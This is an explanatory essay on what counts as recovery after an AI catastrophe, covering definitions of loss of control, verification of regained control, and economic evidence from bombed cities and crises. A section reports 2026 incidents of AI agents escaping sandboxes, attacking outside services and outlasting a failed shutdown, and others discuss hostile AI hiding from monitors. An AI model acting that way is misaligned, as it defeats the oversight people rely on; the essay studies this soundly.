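# What counts as recovery after an AI catastrophe

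## Why is it unclear what "recovery" means?

Recovery from an AI catastrophe is the return of surviving humanity to some acceptable condition after AI systems have caused a global disaster. Two groups of researchers use the word "recovery" to mean different things. Security researchers plan for incidents in which people lose control of an AI system and have to regain it. Philosophers and risk researchers ask whether a civilization could be rebuilt after collapsing from any cause.

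The difference matters because survivors could meet one standard and miss another. They might switch off every dangerous machine but stay poor for centuries. Or they might rebuild their cities and factories but live under a government that nobody can remove.

### The basic terms

An AI catastrophe is a global disaster caused by AI systems, including the damage people do in stopping them. No sharp threshold separates a global disaster from a smaller one. Under a loose benchmark from the risk researchers Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in economic losses is enough to count as global, while 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in losses is too little. In *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, a critique of the field's vocabulary, the pseudonymous writer Arepo (2022) points out that Covid-19, with perhaps 20 million deaths, probably meets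 this benchmark, although it is uncertain whether people in the field treat it as a global catastrophe.

A definition of recovery should include the damage done in stopping the AI, because stopping it could be as deadly as the attack. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes escalating responses, from isolating a single system to shutting down power and production. A shutdown on that scale would probably affect billions of people through the loss of food, water and medical supplies, and Gruetzemacher would reserve it for cases where humans are about to lose power over their own future.

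The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment that more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, gives the standard definition of loss of control. It is a situation in which general-purpose AI systems, meaning those that can perform many kinds of task, are under nobody's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some dismiss it as implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction.

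The wording has changed. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and the executive summary of the 2026 edition keeps that phrase. The same incident can count as a loss of control under one version and not the other. If everyone knows that cutting the power would stop a rogue system but kill millions, a clear path exists, though an extremely harmful one. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces, has no such condition. It refers only to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. An incident that engineers reverse in an afternoon could therefore fall under the European definition and outside the international one. Some experts thus include the difficulty of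 recovery in their definition of the disaster itself.

Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, meaning the best long-term futures still open to humanity, however unlikely they are. (Some philosophers would rather count the loss of expected value, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability.) In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) distinguishes three types: human extinction; unrecoverable collapse, which leaves a world without civilization; and unrecoverable dystopia, "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave examples of the two types that leave survivors. A catastrophe might ruin the environment so badly that people live as foragers forever, or a totalitarian regime might gain global power and hold humanity in what he called a world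 in chains.

### How much hangs on "unrecoverable"

Collapse and dystopia require a theory of recovery, but extinction doesn't, because nobody remains to recover. According to *Existential catastrophe*, a reference page on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, a collapse is existential only if it is global and irreversible. A global collapse that people can reverse is only a global catastrophe. Two AI attacks could therefore kill the same number of people and wreck the same power stations, yet be classified differently because the survivors of only one attack ever rebuild.

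People living through the aftermath may be unable to tell which class they are in. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers an observer speaking shortly after a dictatorship has used AI to take over the world. If an existential catastrophe is an event that in fact destroys most of the value of humanity's future, this observer cannot be certain that one has happened, because the regime may turn out to be short-lived. People can also mistakenly expect a recovery. In Greaves's "Secret lock-in" case, a resistance movement forms and people reasonably hope to overthrow the dictators within their lifetimes, so most would describe themselves as waiting for recovery. Only the regime's inner core knows that AI technology has made the regime permanent.

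Ord's standard is less strict than the word "unrecoverable" suggests. Michael Aird notes in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* that Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague and includes cases in which "some remote chance of recovery" remains. Aird would make this explicit by defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of the vast majority of humanity's potential. A dystopia also does not have to last forever to count as an existential catastrophe. Ord thinks that such regimes must end eventually, and that they are existential catastrophes because they leave humanity much more likely to go extinct or collapse than to fulfil its potential.

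So "unrecoverable" is a judgement about probability, and Arepo argues that this leaves the category without clear boundaries. Some researchers think that a single serious setback would make long-term success very unlikely. Under sufficiently pessimistic assumptions, the present world already counts as unrecoverable. Arepo would drop the category and instead estimate how much each event raises the chance of premature extinction. By this measure, even the 2008 financial crisis gets a small positive score.

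The objection is a good one against treating recoverable and unrecoverable disasters as two natural kinds. It is weaker against the word itself, because a category with a blurred edge can still have clear members, and Ord's foragers on a ruined planet are surely one. Arepo's replacement has a similar problem, because someone has to define success before estimating the odds that humanity succeeds after a disaster.

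Ord's answer is demanding. He writes that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds what it has achieved so far, merely freezing the present state of affairs would be an existential catastrophe. His example is an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress, after which people could still live as well as they do now. By Ord's definition, a civilization could therefore regain everything it had before a disaster and still not have recovered in the sense that "unrecoverable" requires. Much of the literature on collapse measures recovery differently.

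### How writers have used the word

Arepo reviewed several well-known texts on existential risk and found that they use "recovery" to mean different things. Some mean the return of industry. William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, for example, has a section on whether humanity would recover from extreme catastrophes. It never defines the term, but its account ends with the first industrial revolution and its spread from Britain to other countries. Other texts mean technology equivalent to today's. In the most ambitious usage Arepo found, civilization has recovered once it again has a space programme with the potential to colonize space.

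"Recovery" can mean regaining industry, regaining current technology, or going on to settle other planets. These are very different achievements. Britain industrialized roughly two centuries before anyone had a smartphone, and nobody has yet settled another planet. The meaning can also shift within a single text. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* treats recovery as the recovery of industry in a figure, but introduces that figure by describing recovery towards the state of the current civilization. In a post on the path to recovery, Luisa Rodriguez writes about regaining current levels of technology in her summary, but about regaining industry in the detailed discussion. Without warning of the switch, readers may take an argument about steam engines and coal as support for a claim about microchips.

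Arepo's survey covers only a handful of texts in a paragraph and a footnote, so it shows that usage varies but not how often each meaning occurs. More examples are easy to find. *Adaptation to and Recovery from Global Catastrophe*, from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, describes survivors who adapt, recover civilization and perhaps go on to colonize space, so it treats space settlement as a stage after recovery rather than part of it. *How long until recovery after collapse* uses population as a proxy, and by that measure most declines in the early societies it covers took 100 to 500 years to reverse.

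Even a writer who uses one meaning of "recovery" consistently will find it hard to compare a rebuilt civilization with an earlier one, because the rebuilt one would not repeat the old sequence of inventions. Arepo borrows an example from Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*, in which a rebooted society builds traditional windmills and uses them to generate electricity for local grids. It is not obvious whether that society is ahead of the nineteenth century or behind it. Any claim that a future technology is "equivalent" to today's has the same problem.

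Arepo proposes asking how likely civilization is to reach the stars. This accounts for the possibility that getting from industry to space may be harder than rebuilding industry, and it allows for civilizations that recover and then regress, perhaps many times. But it assumes that a good future is a very large one. In the same essay, Arepo complains that the standard vocabulary counts a civilization that lives happily on Earth until the sun dies as a failure, yet a test of recovery based only on reaching the stars would do the same.

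### Three criteria and a hypothetical case

Nothing in Arepo's survey concerns control over machines, presumably because the texts deal with collapse in general. That omission is serious after an AI catastrophe because an AI, unlike a nuclear winter, could hide and become active again once power is restored. With control added, three criteria cover most of what writers have meant by "recovery".

"Recovery" can mean regained control, rebuilt capacity or restored prospects. Humanity has regained control when humans can again direct, correct and shut down the AI systems that matter. It has rebuilt capacity when population, production, knowledge and technology are back at a stated standard. Its prospects are restored when the chance of a good long-term future is again about what it was before the catastrophe.

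Researchers who start from one criterion tend to find that they need another. Gruetzemacher writes about incident management, where recovery traditionally means getting systems running again after engineers have dealt with an intruder. But Gruetzemacher concludes that restoring systems quickly is not enough, and that a recovery would be inadequate if it concentrated power or closed off future options.

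A hypothetical case makes the criteria easier to compare. A misaligned AI system, one whose goals conflict with its builders' intentions, tries to take over the world. Governments stop it by shutting down networks and power across much of the planet. The attack and the shutdown together kill 800 million people, about a tenth of everyone alive. An emergency council ends the crisis. Forty years later, economic output has returned to its old level, but the council still rules and a ban on large-scale computing remains in force.

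An observer in year 40 could look up the output figures, but would find it much harder to learn whether a copy of the AI survives on a forgotten device, whether anyone could remove the council, or whether a later generation will be able to lift the ban.

### What turns on the choice

The criterion chosen for recovery affects which risks get priority. Greaves reports the argument that even a tiny reduction in the probability of an existential catastrophe could have enormous expected value, because so much is at stake. People who accept this argument will give high priority to existential risks and lower priority to disasters they believe humanity would recover from.

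The definition of recovery can greatly change an estimate of existential risk, as some invented figures show. Suppose analysts put the chance of a civilization-wrecking AI attack this century at 5%. If they count regained industry as recovery and think survivors would achieve it 95 times in 100, the attack contributes 0.25 percentage points to existential risk. If they require restored prospects and think survivors would achieve them only 60 times in 100, it contributes 2 percentage points, eight times as much. The definition would also affect how much is spent on preparation, and on what. Food reserves and spare power equipment help rebuild capacity, but someone who cares about restored prospects will also want to fund measures that help legitimate government survive the emergency.

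The criterion for recovery also determines when emergency measures end. Against an AI that is actively resisting, Gruetzemacher would keep each containment measure in place until verification is complete, because lifting it too early would put everyone back where they started. But the harm from a shutdown grows every week. The only method Gruetzemacher regards as certain to neutralize the threat is leaving some or all of the measures in place indefinitely, which would satisfy a test of control but hold back rebuilding. Suppose the council in the hypothetical case had received its powers "until recovery". If recovery refers to economic output, the mandate ends in year 40, but if it refers to control over AI, the mandate lasts until somebody, probably the council itself, certifies that the threat has gone.

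The meaning of a forecast also depends on how recovery is defined. A 90% chance of recovery is reassuring if it refers to a return to 2026 living standards, but much less so if it refers to the return of coal mines and railways. Some published figures leave out recovery without any notice to the reader. Convergence Analysis observes that people often write "existential risk" when they mean only extinction, so a figure with that label may omit every future in which survivors fail to rebuild. Timing is ambiguous too. When Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next 100 years, he counts disasters whose point of no return falls within the century, even if the worst effects come later. A forecaster who waits for deaths or lost output would date the same disaster later, possibly after the century ends.

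## When have humans regained control?

The simplest test of regained control is whether people can switch the AI off. In the hypothetical case, the council passes this test as soon as its shutdown works, even though the survivors might still be unable to run a hospital, use a bank or decide when the networks come back on. Some researchers therefore define control by what people can achieve, and treat the ability to switch the AI off as only one part of it.

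### Control as setting and achieving goals

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) say that most writing on loss of control never explains what control is. They define it as the ability to set "plausibly attainable goals" and reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world that somebody wants and that isn't certain to happen whatever people do, so nobody controls the sunrise. A lottery winner isn't in control either, because nobody can win reliably without cheating.

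This definition covers people's control over their own affairs. It doesn't require control over an AI, and people can have one without the other. Courts could lose control of trials if AI-generated fake evidence overwhelmed them, even if no AI took charge of the courts. People might also keep control of what they care about without directly commanding the AI systems around them, though whether that would be good enough is a separate question.

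Chin and colleagues think that anyone in control needs four things. People must be able to set goals and change the ones that fail. They need a working control loop, which means sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, intervening, and then sensing again. They need enough capacity to cope with whatever disturbs their plans, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. Finally, the bodies that do the work must have compatible goals. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a year fails, and so does a heater too weak for a blizzard. A strong heater set never to run at full power also fails, because control depends on what the system will do in practice.

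An off switch gives people a way to intervene, but that isn't enough for control. The council might be able to cut the power to any building within minutes but have no way of noticing a rogue system, or have plans only for the attack that has already happened. People can also have a working switch and stop checking whether they need to use it. This would be an example of what *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* describes as a passive form of loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight.

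Chin and colleagues argue that people have control of a system, even if imperfect, when they can observe it and intervene in ways that reliably bring about what they want. Some social theorists deny that anyone can control a society, because they think outsiders can only disturb a complex system, not command it. Chin and colleagues reply that without the word "control", it would be hard to distinguish people who can steer events from people who cannot. On their account, control comes in degrees and always belongs to somebody in particular. A city could regain control of its water supply long before humanity regains control of AI, and a council could have control that the public lacks.

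One weakness of the definition as a test of recovery is that Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to the context and to whoever sets the goals. People who have lived under a computing ban for 40 years may stop wanting what computers once provided. If they now aim only for good harvests and warm houses, and reliably get both, they count as in control, although their grandparents could do far more. To judge whether they have *regained* control, an observer would have to hold the goals fixed, for example by asking whether these people could safely run a global computer network if they wanted one.

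### Costly or impossible

Gruetzemacher bases his classification on the two halves of the international definition, "extremely costly" and "impossible", because they call for different work. Governments need a plan for the response and for what follows if regaining control is extremely costly, but if it is impossible, their only option is to prevent the situation from arising.

People can survive in an "impossible" case. Gruetzemacher expects these cases to range from dystopia to the complete marginalization of humanity, and to last indefinitely. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which draws on 130 earlier works, instead calls a loss of control "bounded" if it is difficult but not impossible to contain, and "strict" if it is permanent and ends in human extinction. A permanent AI regime that kept people alive would be an impossible case for Gruetzemacher, but it would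 fit neither of Apollo's categories.

Gruetzemacher argues that physical safeguards, if people install them early enough, could make it possible to regain control in some cases where it would otherwise be impossible, though the losses would be extreme. Regaining control also depends on whether people are willing to accept those losses. This is one reason he wants governments to prepare food and medical supplies, since leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they expect their population to survive it.

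Survivors may not know whether they can still regain control. If they have failed for 20 years, the task could be impossible, or it could require more effort or sacrifice than they have made so far.

### Why containment is not enough

Gruetzemacher sets out a sequence of three stages for the extremely costly cases. Containment stops the AI from operating freely, though the AI may still exist and even be running. Threat neutralization then removes the AI, or whatever made it dangerous. Recovery repairs the damage, including any damage caused by containment.

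Containment limits what an AI can do without changing what it would do if the limits were removed. Gruetzemacher therefore expects the danger to be nearly as great as before if people lift the limits too early. Similarly, a hospital can stop an infection from spreading by isolating a patient, but it has to continue the isolation for as long as the patient is infectious.

Removing the threat is easier in accidental incidents than in adversarial ones. Gruetzemacher calls an incident accidental if no AI is trying to escape control, as when many systems interact too fast for people to follow. People may be able to end such an incident by switching off whatever links the systems. In an adversarial incident, an AI works against the people trying to remove it, so they cannot assume it is gone just because they no longer detect it.

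Gruetzemacher says that recovery can begin with containment alone, although it will be easier and less painful once the threat is gone. The survivors in the hypothetical case rebuilt this way, so we can infer from their 40 years of growth that containment held, but not whether anyone removed the AI.

### What evidence would show that control is back?

Under Gruetzemacher's framework, governments would end containment only after verification. He calls verification crucial and very challenging, but leaves how to do it outside the framework's scope.

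The most obvious evidence that humans have regained control is that nothing has happened for a long time. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely a surviving AI would have been to reveal itself. The more effectively a ban keeps such an AI from acting, the weaker the evidence is. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that analysts initially put the chance of a surviving copy at 30%. If such a copy had a 20% chance of revealing itself in any year, 40 quiet years would reduce their estimate to less than 0.01%. If the chance were 2% a year, the estimate would fall only to 16%. If the AI could not or would not act while the ban lasted, the estimate would stay at 30%.

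Apollo Research similarly argues that the safety of advanced AI in general must be assured in advance and cannot be inferred from the absence of incidents. It uses the term "suspended" loss of control for a world in which an AI system has enough ability and access for a single malfunction to cause a disaster, but no disaster has happened yet. The safeguards may be working, or nothing may have triggered a malfunction yet. Each change in what the AI can do, or in what people let it do, brings another chance of disaster.

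Whether the safeguards have passed tests that they could have failed is a more usable standard for regained control than proof. Proof is too strict a requirement because the world before the catastrophe would not have met it either. Apollo considers a completely safe world highly implausible and impossible to verify. If that is right, survivors who still had advanced AI could never prove that they had it under control.

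The four conditions that Chin and colleagues list suggest what to test. Inspectors could plant a harmless imitation of a rogue system and see whether the monitors notice it. They could order an unannounced stop and time how long the machines take to halt. Authorities could restore the networks in one isolated region, where a surviving AI could reveal itself but would have little room to spread. The people who run these tests should not also run the safeguards or owe their jobs to the emergency. A capable adversary might recognize a test and stay quiet, so even a perfect record would leave some doubt, but it would be better evidence than decades without an incident when no incident was possible.

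### Control that lasts only while the networks are off

Suppose the tests show that the ban works and that nothing else would. The survivors can still count as being in control, even though they cannot direct or correct the AI and can only deny it machines to run on, because all control depends on something staying in place. Much of the Netherlands would flood if the Dutch stopped maintaining their dikes and pumps, but few people would say the Dutch have failed to control the water.

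The dikes let the Dutch do nearly everything else they want, whereas a ban on all large-scale computing rules out a great deal of science, medicine and trade. If control is the ability to set and achieve goals, the survivors have secured one goal by giving up many others. A permanent safeguard could reasonably count as control if it is reliable and leaves most other goals within reach. By that standard, the council in year 40 has contained the AI but has not regained control. A later government that needed only a few narrow restrictions might have regained it.

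### The OpenAI incidents of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, twice had to stop its own AI agents and then decide when it was safe to continue. In July, agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). According to OpenAI's August account, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI was the company best placed to deal with the agents, but it found only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that they were probably its own.

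Warning signs appeared weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents were trying to complete cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI found evidence that its training might have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the attack. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the workloads it considered riskiest and did not monitor every workload in which models used tools, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

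OpenAI immediately paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes a staged return, in which OpenAI held back its largest planned run while it used smaller ones to test the models' behaviour and the new safeguards. OpenAI started the large run on 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* the following month. By starting it, the company in effect judged that it was back in control.

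The next escape came 23 days later, on 20 September, when a research model that OpenAI was training used a configuration error to reach the internet and contacted another company's chatbot. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). In July, by contrast, the UK's AI Security Institute had trouble with OpenAI models in a separate evaluation and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it, as OpenAI acknowledges.

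Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the security upgrades that followed the July attack had proved insufficient. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, adds that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again.

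The second pause lasted 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October with no internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out. It had kept a few connections open for purposes such as logging, and the agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is a much weaker claim than that no route exists.

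OpenAI's control now depends partly on a network being off. The company will keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that OpenAI has not said what those improvements would look like. The restriction is mild, because the agents can use a stored copy of web material and OpenAI says that training does not need the live internet. It is closer to a dike than to the council's ban. But it has no stated condition for ending, and the council has the same problem on a much larger scale.

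OpenAI has also rebuilt the system it uses to stop models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a report in Russian, describes a central system that can halt any research job within 35 seconds of the decision to intervene. If the system breaks down, the most advanced research models stop working until it is repaired, so a failure like September's should now shut the model down instead of leaving it running.

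Outsiders have been able to check only part of this. On 22 October the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several more weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI has since agreed to give researchers from four organizations access to its internal systems. Inc. Russia reports that one of them, Apollo Research, may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material. On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the safety of its testing, citing at least 80 incidents. The company denies that it systematically neglected safety.

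### What cases this small can show

None of these incidents was a loss of control in the international sense, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. OpenAI owned the computers it was training its models on, and it could stop work for 11 days without disrupting essentials such as food supplies. The July agents were trying to complete tests, and nothing suggests that they were seeking power. The incidents are therefore poor evidence about whether people could remove a hostile AI and how long that would take.

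These cases are better evidence of how easily people can misjudge their own safeguards. OpenAI had expert staff, intact equipment and a recent failure to learn from, yet its decision to restart looked premature within a month. Survivors of a catastrophe would probably have worse records and fewer experts, so they would be more likely to wrongly declare the danger over. But their incentives would differ from OpenAI's, which had reasons to resume work because, as it wrote in August, its new security standards had caused great cost and delay to its research. People who had just lived through 800 million deaths might make the opposite mistake and keep a ban in force for decades after the last copy of the AI was gone.

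## When has civilization been rebuilt?

Economic output is back at its old level in year 40 of the hypothetical case, so an economist might say the survivors have rebuilt. A demographer or an engineer could give a different date, or none.

### What to measure

Suppose everyone has enough to eat by year 2. Most factories are intact, so industry restarts within five years, once power and transport return. Replacing the 800 million dead takes about 11 years if the population grows by 1% a year, and never happens if births only match deaths. Output takes the full 40 years to recover. Present-day technology has not returned, because the ban on large-scale computing is still in force. Some of these dates are invented, but they show how much the date of recovery can depend on the measure.

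The answer also depends on whether output is measured in total or per person. If the population kept growing at 1% a year, it would reach about 10.7 billion in year 40, and output per person would be a quarter lower than before the catastrophe.

In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) chart several possible futures for civilization and deliberately leave the vertical axis unlabelled. They think the choice of measure depends partly on ethics, so people who agree on the data could still disagree about whether civilization has recovered. Someone who values total wellbeing has more reason to track population than someone who values average wellbeing. Someone who gives priority to the worst off will want to know how the survivors share what they produce.

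The number of people each farmer can feed is probably a better measure of rebuilding than total food production, which shows whether people can eat but not whether they have time for anything else. With the farming methods Britain had after its agricultural revolution, one worker could support about five others, who could then become smiths, doctors or teachers. A society that needs nearly everyone in the fields to feed itself meets the food standard but has little capacity to meet any other.

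The recovery of scientific knowledge is hard to date because people can own a book without being able to do what it describes. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and many would survive even a nuclear war. But builders mostly lost the ability to make concrete structures and did not regain it until 1824, although the Pantheon stood in Rome the whole time. Small populations also tend to lose skills, because most pupils end up slightly worse than their teachers and a small group has few exceptional pupils to make up for it. A useful test of knowledge would be whether anyone can still make the vaccine or the transformer, and whether they are training successors.

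### Level and trend

Even after choosing a measure, an observer has to choose a baseline. Level recovery is a return to the old amount, while trend recovery is a return to the path the measure would have followed without the catastrophe. If output was growing by 2% a year when a catastrophe cut it in half, the dates of both kinds of recovery depend on how fast the economy grows afterwards.

| Annual growth after the catastrophe | Years to regain the old level | Years to regain the old trend |
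|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 | Never |
| 2% | 35 | Never |
| 3% | 23 | 71 |
| 4% | 18 | 36 |

If a catastrophe halves output, regaining the old level takes 35 years at 2% annual growth. Returning to the old trend is harder because the trend itself keeps rising by 2% a year. If output also grows at 2%, it stays at half of trend forever. If it grows at 4%, it gains just under 2% on the trend each year (1.04/1.02) and catches up after about 36 years. By then, compared with the trend, people have gone without goods and services worth about 13 years of output at the old level.

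In the hypothetical case, 40 more years of 2% annual growth would have raised output to 2.2 times its level before the catastrophe. The survivors have regained only that earlier level, which is 45% of what output would have been on trend.

The trend is the better baseline for judging losses from the catastrophe, because it accounts for the growth people missed. But nobody can observe how fast the economy would have grown without the catastrophe. If analysts assumed 3% growth instead of 2%, their estimate of the shortfall in year 40 would rise from 55% to 69%. An AI catastrophe makes the problem worse, because some of the earlier growth may have come from running the AI systems that caused it. Survivors might reasonably not count that growth as a loss.

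Recovering to the level before the catastrophe can be harder than recovering to the earlier trend. If world population would have shrunk even without the catastrophe, it could return to that trend without ever regaining its earlier size.

### Bombed cities

Historical disasters show that both kinds of recovery are possible, at least for parts of a country. The Allied bombing of Japan in the Second World War is a useful test because it did enormous damage and ended on a known date. Davis and Weinstein, in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, measured the share of the national population living in each of 303 Japanese cities. They compared growth in these shares between 1940 and 1947 with growth afterwards, and used deaths and destroyed buildings per head to isolate the part of the wartime change due to bombing.

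Davis and Weinstein estimated how cities' wartime losses were related to their later growth. A coefficient of zero would mean that the losses were permanent, and −1 would mean that cities later regained everything they had lost. For growth up to 1960 they found −1.05, so the typical city was back to its old relative size within 15 years of the war's end. They then allowed for how fast each city had been growing before the war. By this stricter standard, which measures recovery to the prewar trend rather than the prewar level, cities had made up only about three-quarters of the loss by 1960, but all of it by 1965.

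Even Hiroshima, where the bomb immediately killed about a fifth of the population by the study's figures, returned to its prewar trend. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* (2024) uses block-by-block data to show that the city's pattern of homes and jobs recovered within five years. Davis and Weinstein's *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (2004), which covers 114 Japanese cities and eight manufacturing industries, finds that cities typically regained their share of manufacturing too.

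These results are less encouraging for a global catastrophe than they look. In the cities with casualties, deaths averaged only 1% of the population, and most of the population loss came from refugees, who could return. The studies also measured each city's share of a national total. If the bombers had killed half the people in every Japanese city and village, those shares would have stayed the same and the studies would have found no damage. They show that people rebuilt in the same places, but not how long Japan as a whole took to recover.

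Not every bombed country followed the Japanese pattern. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* describes research on Germany in which West German cities recovered much as Japan's did, while East German cities diverged. Both had suffered Allied bombing, so the conditions under which people rebuild may matter as much as the initial damage. Political effects can also persist after cities regain their size. Inoue, Weinstein and Yamagishi (2025), in *Martyrs, Morale, and Militarism*, estimate that without the American area bombing, Japan's Liberal Democratic Party would have won a two-thirds majority in the lower house, the first step towards revising the pacifist constitution.

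### Economic crises

National output has a worse record of recovery than the bombed cities. In *Growth Dynamics*, Cerra and Saxena (2008) found that losses from financial crises, and from some political crises, were highly persistent across a large set of rich and poor countries. Their later summary, *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (2018), covers 190 countries and puts the average lasting loss at about 5% of output after a balance-of-payments crisis and 10% after a banking crisis. The IMF's Chinese edition of the summary adds a figure of about 15% for countries that had both at once.

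On the traditional view, output falls below trend in a recession and then grows unusually fast until it catches up. Cerra and Saxena found that growth typically returned only to its normal rate, as in the 2% row of the table, where people regain the old level but never the old trend. Using data from 1974 to 2012, they found permanent losses on average after all types of recession, including those that began with external shocks or small policy mistakes.

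Cerra and Saxena report that countries do not usually grow especially fast before crises and recessions. This weakens the objection that the trend before a crisis may have been an unsustainable boom, so that the lost output was never really available. The objection still has some force for a single country with an obvious bubble, but it doesn't easily explain an average over so many countries. Cerra and Saxena also report that their results on financial crises hold when they allow for the possibility that slowing growth caused the crisis.

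Civil wars were a partial exception, because some of the lost output came back. An AI attack might not follow the same pattern, even if economies do recover better from physical destruction than from financial crises. The attack might mostly cause physical damage, but a global shutdown of networks would also cut off payments, credit and trade, so it would resemble a war and a banking crisis at the same time. These averages also come from much smaller losses than a halving of output.

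### Rebuilding without an outside world

In almost all of these cases, some people or places nearby were undamaged. The atomic bomb destroyed the centre of Hiroshima but not its outskirts. Refugees from other Japanese cities had somewhere to go, and countries in a banking crisis could usually still buy machines and fuel from abroad. China cut the share of its workforce in farming from about 80% to 25% in only 50 years, but it could use technology and expertise from countries that had already industrialized.

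Survivors of a global catastrophe may have no such help. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute warns that they could be living in small, isolated communities without global trade, and would have to rebuild on their own. Even if most people survived, as in the hypothetical case, every country would need the same scarce parts at the same time. A country that loses its large transformers today can order more from abroad, but if 100 countries lost theirs in the same week, most would have to wait, and the factories that make transformers might have no electricity.

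Unlike the first industrial societies, survivors would know what can work. They could copy the old world's technology much as China copied that of richer countries, so they might manage 4% growth for a while without any new discoveries. This makes a return to the old level more likely than the lack of outside help alone would suggest. It helps less with a return to the old trend, which also includes inventions that people would have made during the lost decades and that survivors therefore couldn't copy.

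### Estimates for a full collapse

Economic history is a reasonable guide to the hypothetical case only if the shutdown does not bring down civilization. Civilization could collapse with far fewer deaths than people might expect. An expert told Rodriguez of a hypothesis among resilience specialists that the world economy would collapse if 40% of people died or stopped working, although she could not find a written source for it. In the hypothetical case only 10% die, but a shutdown could easily keep another 30% from their jobs, bringing the total to 40%.

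Rodriguez defines collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems, including industrial farming, power and effective government, for more than six months. She considers it exceedingly unlikely that humanity would then die out within about a generation if half the population had died and infrastructure was undamaged. She thinks extinction would still be very unlikely if 90% had died, with severe infrastructure damage and a temporary change in climate, and fairly unlikely even if 99.99% had died, leaving 800,000 people. In her estimate, extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

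Rodriguez's main reason is that many separate groups would all have to die out. Suppose 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all 800 die out is about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same odds for each, the chance is about 45%. Rodriguez acknowledges that the calculation depends heavily on independence. A regional drought doesn't affect survivors elsewhere, but a hostile AI that was still operating could look for survivors everywhere. Her estimates are therefore a better guide to an AI catastrophe after people have contained the AI than before.

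Survival does not guarantee that industry returns. In a rough draft on stagnation, written in 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez imagines survivors who have gone back to foraging. She expects them to resume farming within years if the climate is suitable. She first guesses that an industrial revolution would take another 10,000 years if history ran again from the beginning of agriculture, then adjusts this for what survivors would inherit. She estimates that the combined effect of leftover materials and scarcer natural resources would multiply the speed of recovery by 0.5 to 1.5. Surviving knowledge would multiply it by 1.1 to 2, faster population growth by 1.1 to 3, and surviving institutions and values by 5 to 10. Possible hostility to technology would slow it slightly. Together, these factors would make recovery about 3 to 90 times faster, so it would take between 100 and 3,700 years.

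The factor for institutions and values is the largest, and she calls it very speculative. Without it, the same method gives a range of roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years. She also gives a pessimistic estimate of 1,000 to 33,000 years, in case the British industrial revolution was a lucky accident. Natural disasters such as asteroid impacts would probably not kill everyone in that time, so she puts the chance of recovery at 97% to 99.99%. When she published the draft two years later, she had come to think stagnation was somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme global warming could last so long.

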